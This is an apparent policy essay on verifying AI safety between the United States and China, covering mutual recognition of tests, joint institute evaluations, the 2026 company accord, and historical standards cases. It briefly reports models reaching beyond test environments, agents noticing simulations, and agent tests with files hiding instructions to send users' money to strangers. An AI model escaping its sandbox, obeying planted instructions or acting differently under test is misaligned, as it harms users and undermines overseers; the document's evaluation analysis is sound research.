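Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai certifies that a Chinese model cannot help make biological weapons, and an American regulator has to decide whether to accept the certificate instead of running its own test. If the regulator accepted it and China accepted American certificates in return, this would be mutual recognition.

The regulator would first want the laboratory to be accredited. The American and Chinese accreditation bodies have long taken part in international arrangements whose members recognise each other's work on general standards such as ISO 9001, so rivals can manage this step for a factory's quality system. But for a weapons-related test, Washington could object that both the laboratory and its accreditor answer to the Chinese state.

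An arrangement between accreditation bodies does not bind regulators, so the two governments would also need their own agreement. Either could refuse on grounds of national security. A foreign certificate can replace a domestic one only where the law requires a certificate, and the safety accord that American companies signed in September 2026 does not create that requirement.

American experts would then want to repeat some of the tests to see whether they got the same results. They would need the same questions, settings and grading, and access to the same version of the model. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, independent evaluators must be able to choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep doing so over time. An American team that reached the model only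 through a Chinese company's online service would fail this standard if the company could cut off its access after an unwelcome result.

Many rigorous audits also require access to a model's internal workings, which a developer will be reluctant to give a foreign competitor. The Americans could inspect an open-weight model without asking the developer, because anyone can download its trained parameters. But they would learn nothing from it about a more capable model that the company had not released.

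Secrecy is a further problem because the test has to be protected as well as the model. A developer that sees the questions can train the model on them, and questions about weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Rival governments would most want to repeat the chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute has argued for as much openness as possible in evaluation but would still withhold the datasets for these tests.

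The United States and China do not appear to have any agreement of this kind for AI. Participants in the Shanghai round table of July 2026 agreed only to explore mutual recognition of AI test results, which suggests that China had little in place with other countries either. An older trade agreement might cover a product that contains AI, such as a medical scanner, but it would not help with tests for dangerous abilities.

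### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have come closest to testing models together across borders. In November 2024, ten of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

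| Exercise | Leading institutes | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model on two testing platforms |
| February 2025 | Singapore, for the language tests | Two open-weight models in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and United Kingdom | AI agents, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability |

In a pilot comparing testing methods, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the same model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how testing tools could work together better.

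The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to break its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked them.

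Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but the results were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. In some languages, including Mandarin and Malay, the models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Singapore ran all the tests, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing set-ups. The repeats were easy because the models were open-weight, so neither country needed a developer's permission.

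The third exercise was harder because an agent acts through tools, such as a program that sends email, so the institutes had to translate code as well as questions. For the tests on fraud and leaks, they gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to open a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

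Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. Both figures were well below those for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

The institutes were more interested in whether the method worked, and it often did not. The two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, including one that invented personal data as asked and advised people to use "such simulations responsibly".

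Technical faults in a test can make a capable model look harmless. In one task in the hacking tests, the agents were told to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py. Four of ten attempts failed because of this mistake. A keyword search also found signs of technical faults in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their results on fraud and leaks come from a single run per language and model, and that a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Graders who disagree over individual tasks also might not disagree about a model as a whole. Still, a government could hardly justify sanctions with tests this unreliable. In the cheating table's terms, the faults would let some cheats escape and produce some false accusations.

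No American institute took part in the third exercise. The report on the second does not list one either, though Adan and colleagues count the United States as absent only from the third. They found no later joint exercise by November 2026. But the United States has not left the network, and its institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted members in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), said that in the network's discussions it would "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as good measurement.

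Even among these friendly countries, a few institutes did most of the testing. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them. Canada also has no documented run in any of the three exercises. Kenya and Canada may not have minded, but China and the United States probably would, because a state that only grades the answers cannot tell whether its rival ran the agreed model.

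The exercises are therefore good evidence that governments can design tests together and learn from their mistakes, but poor evidence about rivals, because China did not take part and the members had made no promises that the tests could check.

### The American companies' auditors

Six American companies have promised to let outsiders check their safety work. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

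- monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which their models had reached beyond the test environment. One of its aims is to stop models from hacking other systems in ways nobody intended.

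The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By then they will also announce how they plan to implement the controls. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by that date to review compliance.

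Officials in Beijing could not rely on this for much. Each company hires its own auditor, and the published commitments do not require the auditor to be accredited, use an international standard or publish its findings. They also set no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The reports go to the company's own board. If an auditor found that a company had ignored a dangerous result, the Chinese government might never hear of it.

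The accord also sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word, though the company could lose customers or investors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as "deliberately light-touch", with a vague reference to possible laws later.

The six companies also made their promises to the American government and public, not to China. The promises do not limit what the government builds for itself, and no Chinese company has promised anything in return. A foreign ministry could at most use the accord to predict what the six companies will do. It could easily check whether they announce their auditors on time.

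Outside auditors could still become useful to other governments. If the companies' minimum standards became a published standard, and accredited auditors checked companies against it and released a summary, foreign experts would at least know what an audit had covered. A government would still need a reason to believe the auditor, such as the right to send an observer or repeat some of the tests.

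### Whether measurement has to come first

Supporters of shared standards reply, with good reason, that inspectors can verify a promise only if both sides agree on what would count as breaking it. The United States and China have agreed, for example, that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. To make this verifiable, the two countries would need to define how much an AI system can contribute to a decision before it counts as controlling the decision, and what record would show that a human had decided.

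The United States and China may have enough common ground to start on such definitions. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents from the two countries' governments and companies. They found at least moderate overlap in every major risk category except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force.

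Even friendly governments have only begun to agree on how to measure AI systems. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers existing tests that a computer can grade. Evaluators who follow it define what they want to measure, grade every model's answers the same way, and record any changes they make during testing.

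A model may have an ability that it does not show under ordinary settings, so evaluators often have to adjust their prompts to bring it out. But two laboratories that adjust the prompts differently will get different scores. In its guidance, the network leaves each evaluator to balance bringing out abilities against keeping scores comparable, depending on the purpose of the test. That is sensible for a company comparing products, but rival states would need a stricter rule for verification, because a state that wanted to hide an ability could make little effort to find it.

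The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, or how to interpret results. A treaty on dangerous models would need most of these. The institutes plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

Fort considers standards for managing risk suitable for a group that includes the United States and China, but she would leave testing standards and safety thresholds to like-minded countries, because these depend on how much risk a country will accept. That is a good argument about thresholds, but it applies less well to test methods, since the two countries could measure a model in the same way and still disagree about what score is too dangerous. If each develops tests only with like-minded countries, neither will have a method the other accepts when they want to verify something.

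Measurement probably has to come before verification, though the two governments need not finish all of it first. Counting compute is a plausible place to start, since the unit already exists and the hardware leaves evidence outside the developer's control. The governments could agree on a counting rule, try it on a few data centres that each side volunteered, and correct it before either made a promise that depended on it. Tests for dangerous abilities would take longer, and a low compute count would not show that a model was safe.

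## What earlier standards between rivals achieved

Engineers from rival states wrote standards together long before AI, including in tense years of the Cold War. If technical agreement improves political relations, their governments' later actions should show it.

### The Apollo-Soyuz docking system

In 1970 American and Soviet engineers began discussing how their spacecraft could dock with each other. Docking systems of the time typically had a probe on one craft that fit into a cone on the other. Caldwell Johnson, a NASA engineer, had proposed a "neuter" design in which both craft carry the same kind of ring. According to Morgan's chronology of US-Soviet spaceflight, *Competition, Cooperation, and Compromise*, the Soviet engineer Vladimir Syromiatnikov presented his own version in Moscow in late 1971. It had three guide fingers instead of Johnson's four, and it absorbed the shock of contact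 with gears and motors instead of hydraulics.

The final design had three fingers. According to The Space Review's *A history of the APAS docking system*, each team then built its own, quite different hardware to the common standard. Either craft could take the active role, so neither would appear dominant. Smithsonian Magazine calls this an immediate political advantage. The engineers' design meant that neither government had to give way, as one must when two countries argue over protocols A and B.

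Each side also had its own reasons to cooperate. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted a visible sign of détente, the easing of tension between the two countries. NASA needed something to fly between its last Skylab mission in 1974 and the first Space Shuttle. The Soviet Union had lost the race to the moon and could now appear as an equal partner. In May 1972, according to NASA, Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed a cooperation agreement with an article on a joint docking system. The system was meant for future spacecraft as well as a single flight.

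The teams came to rely on each other. After three cosmonauts died on Soyuz 11 in 1971, the Soviet side told NASA, with what Morgan calls "unprecedented frankness", that a cabin leak had killed them. Tom Stafford, who commanded the American crew, later described good faith as "the key to something this technically difficult". But neither government had anything to gain by cheating, since a failed docking would have endangered both crews and embarrassed both countries. Soviet frankness also had limits. When the Americans proposed rules for docking later spacecraft, the Soviet side promised an answer by June 1974, then postponed it to September, and then indefinitely.

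Apollo and Soyuz docked on schedule in July 1975. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a copy of NASA's official history, compares the project with the arms control talks of the same years, which dragged on without a deadline. The engineers had a specific goal and a launch date, which made it harder for either government to stall. The projects planned for after the flight lacked that discipline, and Morgan's chronology shows how much they depended on politics.

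| Year | Cooperation in space | Political background |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Both sides renew the agreement and plan to dock a Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station in 1981 | Détente already weakened by the war in Angola |
| 1978 | NASA postpones the Shuttle-Salyut project indefinitely | Carter administration worried about technology transfer and Soviet human rights |
| 1979 | Shuttle-Salyut collapses | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
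| 1982 | President Reagan lets the agreement expire | Soviet pressure on Poland |
| 1987 | New agreement, with no joint crewed flight | Gorbachev's reforms |
| 1992 | United States and Russia plan to dock a Shuttle with the Mir station | Soviet Union dissolved |
| 1995 | First Shuttle docking with Mir | |

The success of one flight did not protect the next one. Chris Kraft, who directed NASA's space centre in Houston, called the effect of foreign policy on such projects "unfortunate, but a fact of life". Some less prominent work continued, and in December 1983, more than a year after the agreement had expired, a Soviet satellite carried American biological experiments into orbit.

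The design outlasted détente. The United States stopped developing docking systems in the late 1970s, but Syromiatnikov reworked his for the Soviet shuttle, Buran, moving the guide fingers to the inside of the ring to widen the passage. When the United States and Russia decided to cooperate again in 1992, the American shuttle's main contractor bought a docking port from Syromiatnikov's company, Energia. Stafford returned as chairman of the NASA task force that reviewed the Mir dockings. Related hardware later joined the Russian and American parts of the International Space Station.

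The end of the Soviet Union explains why the two countries came together much better than the 1975 standard does. Russia also needed money, and a 1994 contract gave its space agency $400 million for flights, equipment and services. The older design saved the engineers work once their governments had decided to cooperate.

CSIS's *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today* is more optimistic. It credits the mission with beginning to build trust and proposes that the United States and China make their spacecraft able to dock with each other. The history supports the claim about trust for the American and Soviet teams, but hardly for their governments. The article's safety argument is stronger, because a stranded American or Chinese crew could shelter on the other country's station whatever the two governments thought of each other. However, American law restricts NASA's work with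 China, and even the partnership with Russia may not last. The Oman Observer reported on the mission's fiftieth anniversary that there were no immediate plans to continue joint human spaceflight after the International Space Station.

### Soviet membership of ISO and IEC

The Soviet Union was a founding member of ISO in 1947 and also belonged to IEC during the Cold War. It and the United States were members of both during the Cuban missile crisis, détente and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Their relations improved and worsened several times while their membership stayed the same, so membership cannot explain the changes.

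Standards bodies can keep working while their members are openly hostile. The United States boycotted the Moscow Olympics in 1980 and let its space cooperation agreement with the Soviet Union lapse in 1982, but it remained in ISO with the Soviet Union throughout. One likely reason is that few people would have noticed if it had left a committee on screw threads, so leaving would have been a weak protest. That obscurity probably also limited what the committees could do for diplomacy.

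The stakes were also low. The Soviet Union sold few manufactured goods in the West, so a standard that suited American companies did it little harm. Some delegates may have come home with a better opinion of the other side, but the main turning points in the relationship, such as the invasion of Afghanistan and Gorbachev's reforms, had political causes with no obvious connection to standards work.

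### WAPI against Wi-Fi

A dispute over wireless security shows how China behaved after it lost a vote in ISO. In December 2003 the Chinese government announced that all wireless network equipment sold in China would have to use a Chinese standard called WAPI instead of Wi-Fi. *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005) reports that foreign companies could get the technology only by working with one of about two dozen Chinese firms that the government had chosen.

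The Chinese government's official reason for the WAPI rule was that Wi-Fi was insecure. Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was any better and considered the policy typical of Chinese trade barriers in high technology. Chinese companies would have had a head start with WAPI and could have licensed it abroad. American companies wanted to sell in China without redesigning their products or sharing their plans with a competitor. The US government complained that the rule would keep foreign companies out, and the Chinese government postponed it indefinitely.

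China then took WAPI to JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, where it competed with 802.11i, IEEE's security upgrade to Wi-Fi. The Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005, alleging that IEEE was breaking ISO's rules (Government Technology). China Daily (2005) reported that a working group had refused to discuss the two proposals together and asked delegates to vote on the IEEE text. The Chinese side blamed "international monopoly forces".

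The national bodies voted on both proposals in a ballot that ended in March 2006. According to InformationWeek, 22% supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i. A major concern was that China had not been open enough about WAPI's security protocols. That is a reasonable objection, because outsiders cannot judge how secure an encryption method is without seeing how it works. Wi-Fi was also already in wide use, so most countries had little reason to want a second system.

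China asked ISO to annul the vote and accused IEEE of conspiracy, insults and threats (Redmond Channel Partner, *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle*, 2006). ISO arranged a meeting in the Czech Republic in June to hear the appeal, but the Chinese delegation walked out of that too (Route Fifty, *More WiFi*, 2006). Officials still planned to promote WAPI and use it in China, according to a Chinese news agency report cited by Redmond Channel Partner (2006). Blancato (2019), in *Regulate to Dominate*, dates the withdrawal of the project to 2011.

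Yet China stayed in ISO, and over the next decade and a half it joined about 200 more of its committees and subcommittees. Blancato describes a change of strategy, from protecting domestic standards to shaping international ones. Foreign governments could learn from the episode that China would fight hard over a standard, use the appeal procedure, and keep taking part after it lost, which made it more predictable. The change of strategy is weak evidence of trust, because by then Chinese companies were exporting far more technology and had commercial reasons to want standards that foreign customers would accept.

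### Mobile telephony and Huawei

Advocates of common AI standards like to use mobile telephony as an example. In *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails* (Zhu, 2026), the technology entrepreneur Nand Mulchandani cites roaming, which lets a traveller's phone work on foreign networks, as a model for what the United States and China could gain from shared AI standards.

The mobile industry took 30 years to settle on a single standard, which it did only with 4G (Mallinson (2022), in *Global standard setting at 3GPP endangered with Russia’s invasion of Ukraine*). The third generation of mobile networks, 3G, had several competing standards, including a Chinese one, TD-SCDMA. According to China Kennisnetwerk, China developed it to build up its own industry and protect its market. ITU approved TD-SCDMA in 2000 as one of several options. It never caught on abroad, but China gained experience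 of how international standards work.

Western and Chinese companies wrote a single 5G standard together from the start, through the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a consortium of seven standards organisations from China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is 5G?* lists about 700 members of 3GPP in 2021, including Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm. Blancato counted 110 Chinese members and 82 American ones in 2019. The Hudson Institute reported that China had submitted 40% of the proposals for 5G, though the institute thought many were poor.

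Everyone involved had a commercial reason to agree. Manufacturers could sell the same equipment worldwide, operators could choose between suppliers, and companies with patents in the standard could collect royalties from a larger market.

3GPP completed its first full 5G specification in June 2018. Two months later Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks. The United Kingdom and Sweden did the same in 2020, and the United States imposed its own restrictions. Xu's *A Transatlantic Approach to Global Technology Standards Competition with China?* describes a German law that restricts "untrustworthy" suppliers of 5G equipment and refers to the security goals of the EU and NATO.

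These governments did not need to dispute that Huawei's equipment met the standard. Suppose a Huawei base station in Hamburg connects every phone correctly. The standard specifies the signals between the phone and the station, but not what Huawei will put in its next software update or whether it would switch the station off if Beijing ordered it to during a war over Taiwan. German officials have to decide whether to rely on the conduct of the company, and of the state that has power over it, when Germany would suffer if they were wrong. Relying on them in this way requires trust between states in the full sense, which a test of the radio signal cannot provide.

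3GPP is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that a shared standard produces trust. Hundreds of companies worked together for years and finished a text that all of them needed. They had common terms, common tests and regular meetings, three of the things that are supposed to build trust, but several of their governments still decided that Chinese equipment was too dangerous to use. The earlier cases are weaker tests of that view because the Soviet and American delegates in ISO had little trade at stake and the Apollo-Soyuz teams disbanded after one flight.

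A defender could say that 3GPP is an unfair test because it set out to connect phones and never tried to reassure governments, whereas an AI safety standard would at least address the behaviour that worries them. This is a good argument about the content of a standard, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that working together is enough. Security was also not the only reason for the bans. American pressure played a part, and some governments may have welcomed the chance to help Ericsson and Nokia. Relations might have been even worse without 3GPP, although nobody can test that.

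The common standard may even have made the bans easier. The same phone works with both Ericsson and Huawei stations, so an operator can change supplier without its customers having to buy new phones. Replacing the stations is still expensive, but it would cost far more if every supplier used its own system.

The American export restrictions on Huawei damaged the standards work by leading some American companies to leave standards bodies, as Xu notes. Mallinson warned in March 2022 that Russia's invasion of Ukraine also put global standard-setting in 3GPP at risk.

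### What the cases have in common, and how AI differs

Where rivals agreed on a standard, both gained from being able to connect their systems, and neither gained by breaking the agreement. The standards for the docking ring and the 5G signal also left each side free to design the inside of its own product. This made agreement easier, but it meant the standards did not cover what governments most wanted to know about each other, such as Soviet plans for future spacecraft or Huawei's obligations to Beijing. Cooperation on a standard did not clearly improve political relations in any of the four cases. Governments started, stopped and resumed joint work for their own reasons, and the standards affected how easily they could do it.

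Shared standards are less promising for AI than for mobile networks, partly because rivals' AI systems have less need to connect. A bank in Chicago can use an American model for years without exchanging data with a Chinese one, so neither country loses much if they never agree on common safety tests. The commercial pressure that eventually produced a single mobile standard is mostly absent. The main exception is AI agents that trade across borders.

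The behaviour of AI systems is also harder to measure. Engineers can measure a docking ring to the millimetre, and both crews know at once if the latches do not close. A phone that does not follow the standard fails to connect. But an AI model can pass a safety test and still do something dangerous later. Graders also often disagreed in the joint tests of AI agents in 2025. Cheating on an AI standard would therefore be much harder to detect.

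The other large difference is military value. NASA's engineers were relaxed about secrets partly because the Apollo equipment was out of date by the time it flew. When they lent the Soviets a radio, they were already replacing it with a newer model for the Shuttle. The CSIS proposal for docking with China likewise relies on technology that China already has. With AI, however, governments worry most about the newest models, whose secrets are still worth keeping.

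The United States and China could follow NASA's example and begin with models that have no secrets left, such as older ones that anyone can download. They could set a date for a joint test, as the Apollo-Soyuz teams did for their flight, and find out whether their laboratories get the same results. This would be useful practice, but because it would risk little, neither government would learn much about whether it could trust the other with an important model.

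## Do rival states apply the standards they agree on?

A vote in SC 42 does not commit anyone to follow the standard. For a standard to change conduct in China or the United States, the national standards body usually has to adopt it, companies have to follow it, and regulators or customers have to care whether they do. Public catalogues record adoption well, but there is much less evidence of what companies and regulators do afterwards.

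### From an international text to a national one

A country can republish an international standard as its own with no technical changes (identical adoption), or make technical changes and list them (which ISO and IEC call modified adoption). Its experts can also borrow the framework of the international text and write most of the content themselves, or write a national standard without using an international one.

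The United States and China have both adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, identically. ANSI's *Information Technology* (2024) lists the American edition as an "Identical National Adoption". China published its edition, GB/T 45081-2024, in November 2024, and a translated foreword on the commercial site ChineseStandard.net mentions no change except to the title. CEN and CENELEC followed in March 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *March 2026* (2026), so companies in China, the United States and Europe can now work from the same clauses.

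A foreign observer learns from this that neither government's standards system found anything in the text it had to change. That is useful to know, but 42001 was easy to accept because it lets each organisation set many of its own objectives. The European edition also gives a company no presumption of conformity, because the Commission had already ruled 42001 unsuitable for that purpose.

In one respect an observer learns more from a modified adoption, because the list of changes shows where the two sides disagree. If China adopted a standard on data quality but replaced its privacy clause with references to Chinese law, an American reader could find the difference in minutes. Borrowing is harder to interpret, because the reader has to go through the whole text, often in Chinese, to find out what the drafters kept.

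A national standard that makes little use of foreign work is the most ambiguous case. In May 2026 China published GB/Z 177-2026, a series that grades the intelligence of consumer devices such as phones, televisions and car cockpits from L1 to L4. It draws almost entirely on Chinese standards, according to SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2026). The drafters may have rejected foreign work, found none that fitted, or cared only about the home market. SESEC considers the series strongly oriented towards the Chinese market and knew of no official plan to promote it abroad.

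China reports that it has adopted more than 94% of international standards across all fields. SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026) attributes this figure to a former vice-president of a Chinese standards institute but doesn't define "adoption", so the figure may include looser borrowing. According to the same presentation, only 55.5% of the relevant organisations know about a key food safety standard that China made compulsory more than five years ago. Companies can presumably overlook a voluntary AI standard at least as easily.

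### Three texts on AI risk

Risk management suits a closer comparison because ISO and IEC, China and Europe have each written a text on it. The first was ISO/IEC 23894, from February 2023, which gives guidance that any organisation can adapt to its circumstances. Standards.ie's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) lists Australia, Brazil, Denmark, France and Sweden among the countries that adopted it without changes. CEN and CENELEC did the same in February 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024).

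China instead published its own standard, GB/T 46347-2025, in October 2025. It follows the ISO text in describing the process of managing AI risk, but the rest is largely original. SESEC describes it as "neither an adoption nor a modification", with a Chinese model for grading risk and a quantitative method for calculating a product's risk level.

Europe drafted a second standard, EN 18228, even though it had already adopted the ISO one. JTC 21 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry began in May 2026. Germans could comment until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date.

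| | ISO/IEC 23894 | GB/T 46347-2025 | Draft EN 18228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Published | Published | Draft, after public enquiry |
| **Written for** | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI | Developers, users and outside assessors | Providers of AI systems |
| **What the user produces** | A risk process that suits the organisation | A graded risk level | A decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
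| **Link to ISO's work** | Builds on ISO 31000, the general risk standard | Draws on ISO/IEC 23894 for the process | Has an annex on ISO 31000 and takes many definitions from ISO |

A company using the European text and one using the ISO guidance would both identify risks, analyse them, decide which ones matter, act on those and keep monitoring. A foreign expert could therefore find the same kind of record in each company's files. But the conclusions in those records might not be comparable, partly because the texts define "risk" differently.

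ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives belong to the organisation, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The draft of EN 18228 uses the same two components but covers only harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

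### One hiring system, two findings

Suppose a recruitment agency in Munich builds software to screen applicants. Each year 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men apply. The software wrongly rejects 12% of the women and 4% of the men, so 80 more women than men lose an interview they should have had. The software saves the agency €500,000 a year in staff time. The agency's lawyers estimate the chance of a discrimination case at 5% a year and the cost of losing one at €2 million.

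A manager who uses the ISO definition, with profit as the agency's objective, would multiply 5% by €2 million and get an expected loss of €100,000 a year, a fifth of the saving. The manager could record the bias as a moderate risk and accept it.

The AI Act's definition excludes the saving from the calculation. A qualified woman is three times as likely as a qualified man to be wrongly rejected, and this harm affects a fundamental right, freedom from discrimination. The agency would have to reduce the gap or justify what remained.

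The definitions can also differ in the other direction. A week-long software breakdown that forced the agency to pay overtime to sort applications by hand would be a risk to its objectives. It would not count as a risk under the European draft if no applicant was harmed.

Under the ISO definition, the manager could still reach the finding on bias that the European text requires if equal treatment were one of the agency's objectives. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) also advises organisations to talk to the people their AI affects, who can help define what is fair. The European draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the acceptable level, so two European companies could still disagree about whether the same 8-point gap is acceptable.

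An assessor in Shanghai who used GB/T 46347 would add a grade from the Chinese model. Before relying on a "low risk" certificate for the software, a European customer would need to know whose losses the assessor had counted and which threshold the assessor had applied.

According to a note in ISO/IEC 23894, international standards themselves define risk in "significantly different" ways, which often causes confusion. Some, especially in safety, count only bad outcomes as risk. The European drafters followed that tradition and took their definition of risk management from an ISO/IEC guide for medical devices. A difference between a European and a Chinese text may therefore come from a professional habit much older than the rivalry over AI.

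### The generative AI text that China leads

ISO/IEC TS 25568 is a more awkward case for people who hope that shared standards will shape conduct. This technical specification will give guidance on the risks of generative AI, including their sources, who faces them and how to control them. China leads the work, which began in February 2025 in SC 42's trustworthiness group, as DIN's *Information technology* shows.

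In December 2025 the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 discussed a national standard on the same subject. Its main drafters work for Alibaba Cloud and also contribute to the international text. SESEC, which attended the meeting, reports that they had used the ISO document's framework but did not expect its technical content to apply directly in China. They planned changes so large that the result would not even count as a modified adoption. Most of the Chinese experts strongly supported the proposal. Many wanted to publish it before the ISO text, to regulate early and gain a first-mover advantage.

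The engineers from Alibaba Cloud know the text as well as anyone does, and they still expected to replace much of it in China. Misunderstanding might explain why a country that had stayed out of the drafting rejected the text, but it is unlikely to explain what these engineers expected.

They may have had a good reason, because Chinese law on generative AI makes demands that an international document could hardly include. China issued a national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services in April 2025, before the ISO text had reached a committee draft. One of its stricter rules requires developers to get explicit permission to use copyrighted works. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce such rules when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

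The wish for a first-mover advantage has little to do with legal differences and fits better with the view that states compete over standards. A government could benefit from this arrangement by influencing the guidance other countries use while staying free to set its own rules at home. SESEC's report does not show that Chinese officials intended this.

Neither text is finished. The international text reached consultation on its committee draft on 8 May 2026, according to *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, an entry in the catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards body. ISO lists it at the same stage. The Chinese text was still a proposal in December 2025. SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), which covers meetings in May and June, does not mention it, but deals with only some of the working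 groups. The Chinese drafters could still move closer to the ISO text than they expected.

### China's national programme

The generative AI proposal is part of a large programme. By December 2025, China had planned 344 AI standards, of which 136 were national standards and 208 were sector standards, which ministries issue for particular industries. That was 53 more national standards and 11 more sector standards than in July. SESEC's summary of the 2026 meetings gives no newer total.

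Much of the work concerns industrial policy. The committees are writing standards for subjects including chips, data, robots, AI agents and operating systems. One set of protocols would connect processors in large computing clusters, and SESEC describes the goal as computing infrastructure that is "autonomous and controllable". Little in such documents would address foreign governments' fears about dangerous models.

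Three Chinese standards published on 29 December 2025 cover general requirements for large AI models, methods for testing them, and the maturity of the services built on them. CESI, the institute that runs the committee, calls them China's first national framework for evaluating such models. They are meant to support Chinese rules on generative AI and synthetic content. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two parts.

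China therefore has a national way of testing large models before SC 42 has finished its own series on testing AI. A CESI official told the December meeting that China used to rely on foreign testing methods, chips and models, and was moving towards a "closed-loop" system in which it developed all three itself. If Chinese laboratories build their equipment and habits around the national tests, a common method will be harder to introduce later. Chinese experts could also bring their tests to SC 42, but other countries would then have to accept methods they had little part in writing.

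The label "voluntary" can be misleading in China. China labels compulsory national standards GB, recommended ones GB/T and guidance GB/Z. SESEC warns foreign companies that GB/Z documents, which used to attract little attention, increasingly become formal standards and may later affect who can sell in China. ANSI's China newsletter (2026) also reports recent conversions of GB/Z documents into GB/T standards. The guidance on AI agents is optional now but might not be in a few years.

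Foreign companies have some part in this process. In spring 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee set up a group on AI security with 89 members, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud company AWS and Siemens. The group's proposals include two compulsory standards, one for AI services that imitate people and one for AI agents. Employees of American companies can therefore follow how China regulates agents, even if they have little power to change it.

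In September 2025 a Chinese standards body released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open-source models and about losing control of AI. Western researchers worry about both. China could address these risks in its national standards without adopting ISO's, and this might still make other countries safer.

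### Voluntary use in the United States

American divergence is harder to see because there is less national text to compare. The United States has an identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001, but no general federal law requires AI companies to follow it. The best-known American document on AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023, is also voluntary. It organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

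NIST adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and includes good effects as well as bad ones. On this point the United States is closer to ISO than the European draft is, which is another reason not to treat every difference in wording as a sign of rivalry. NIST has also published a table that matches its framework with ISO/IEC 23894. Politics still affects the framework's content. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

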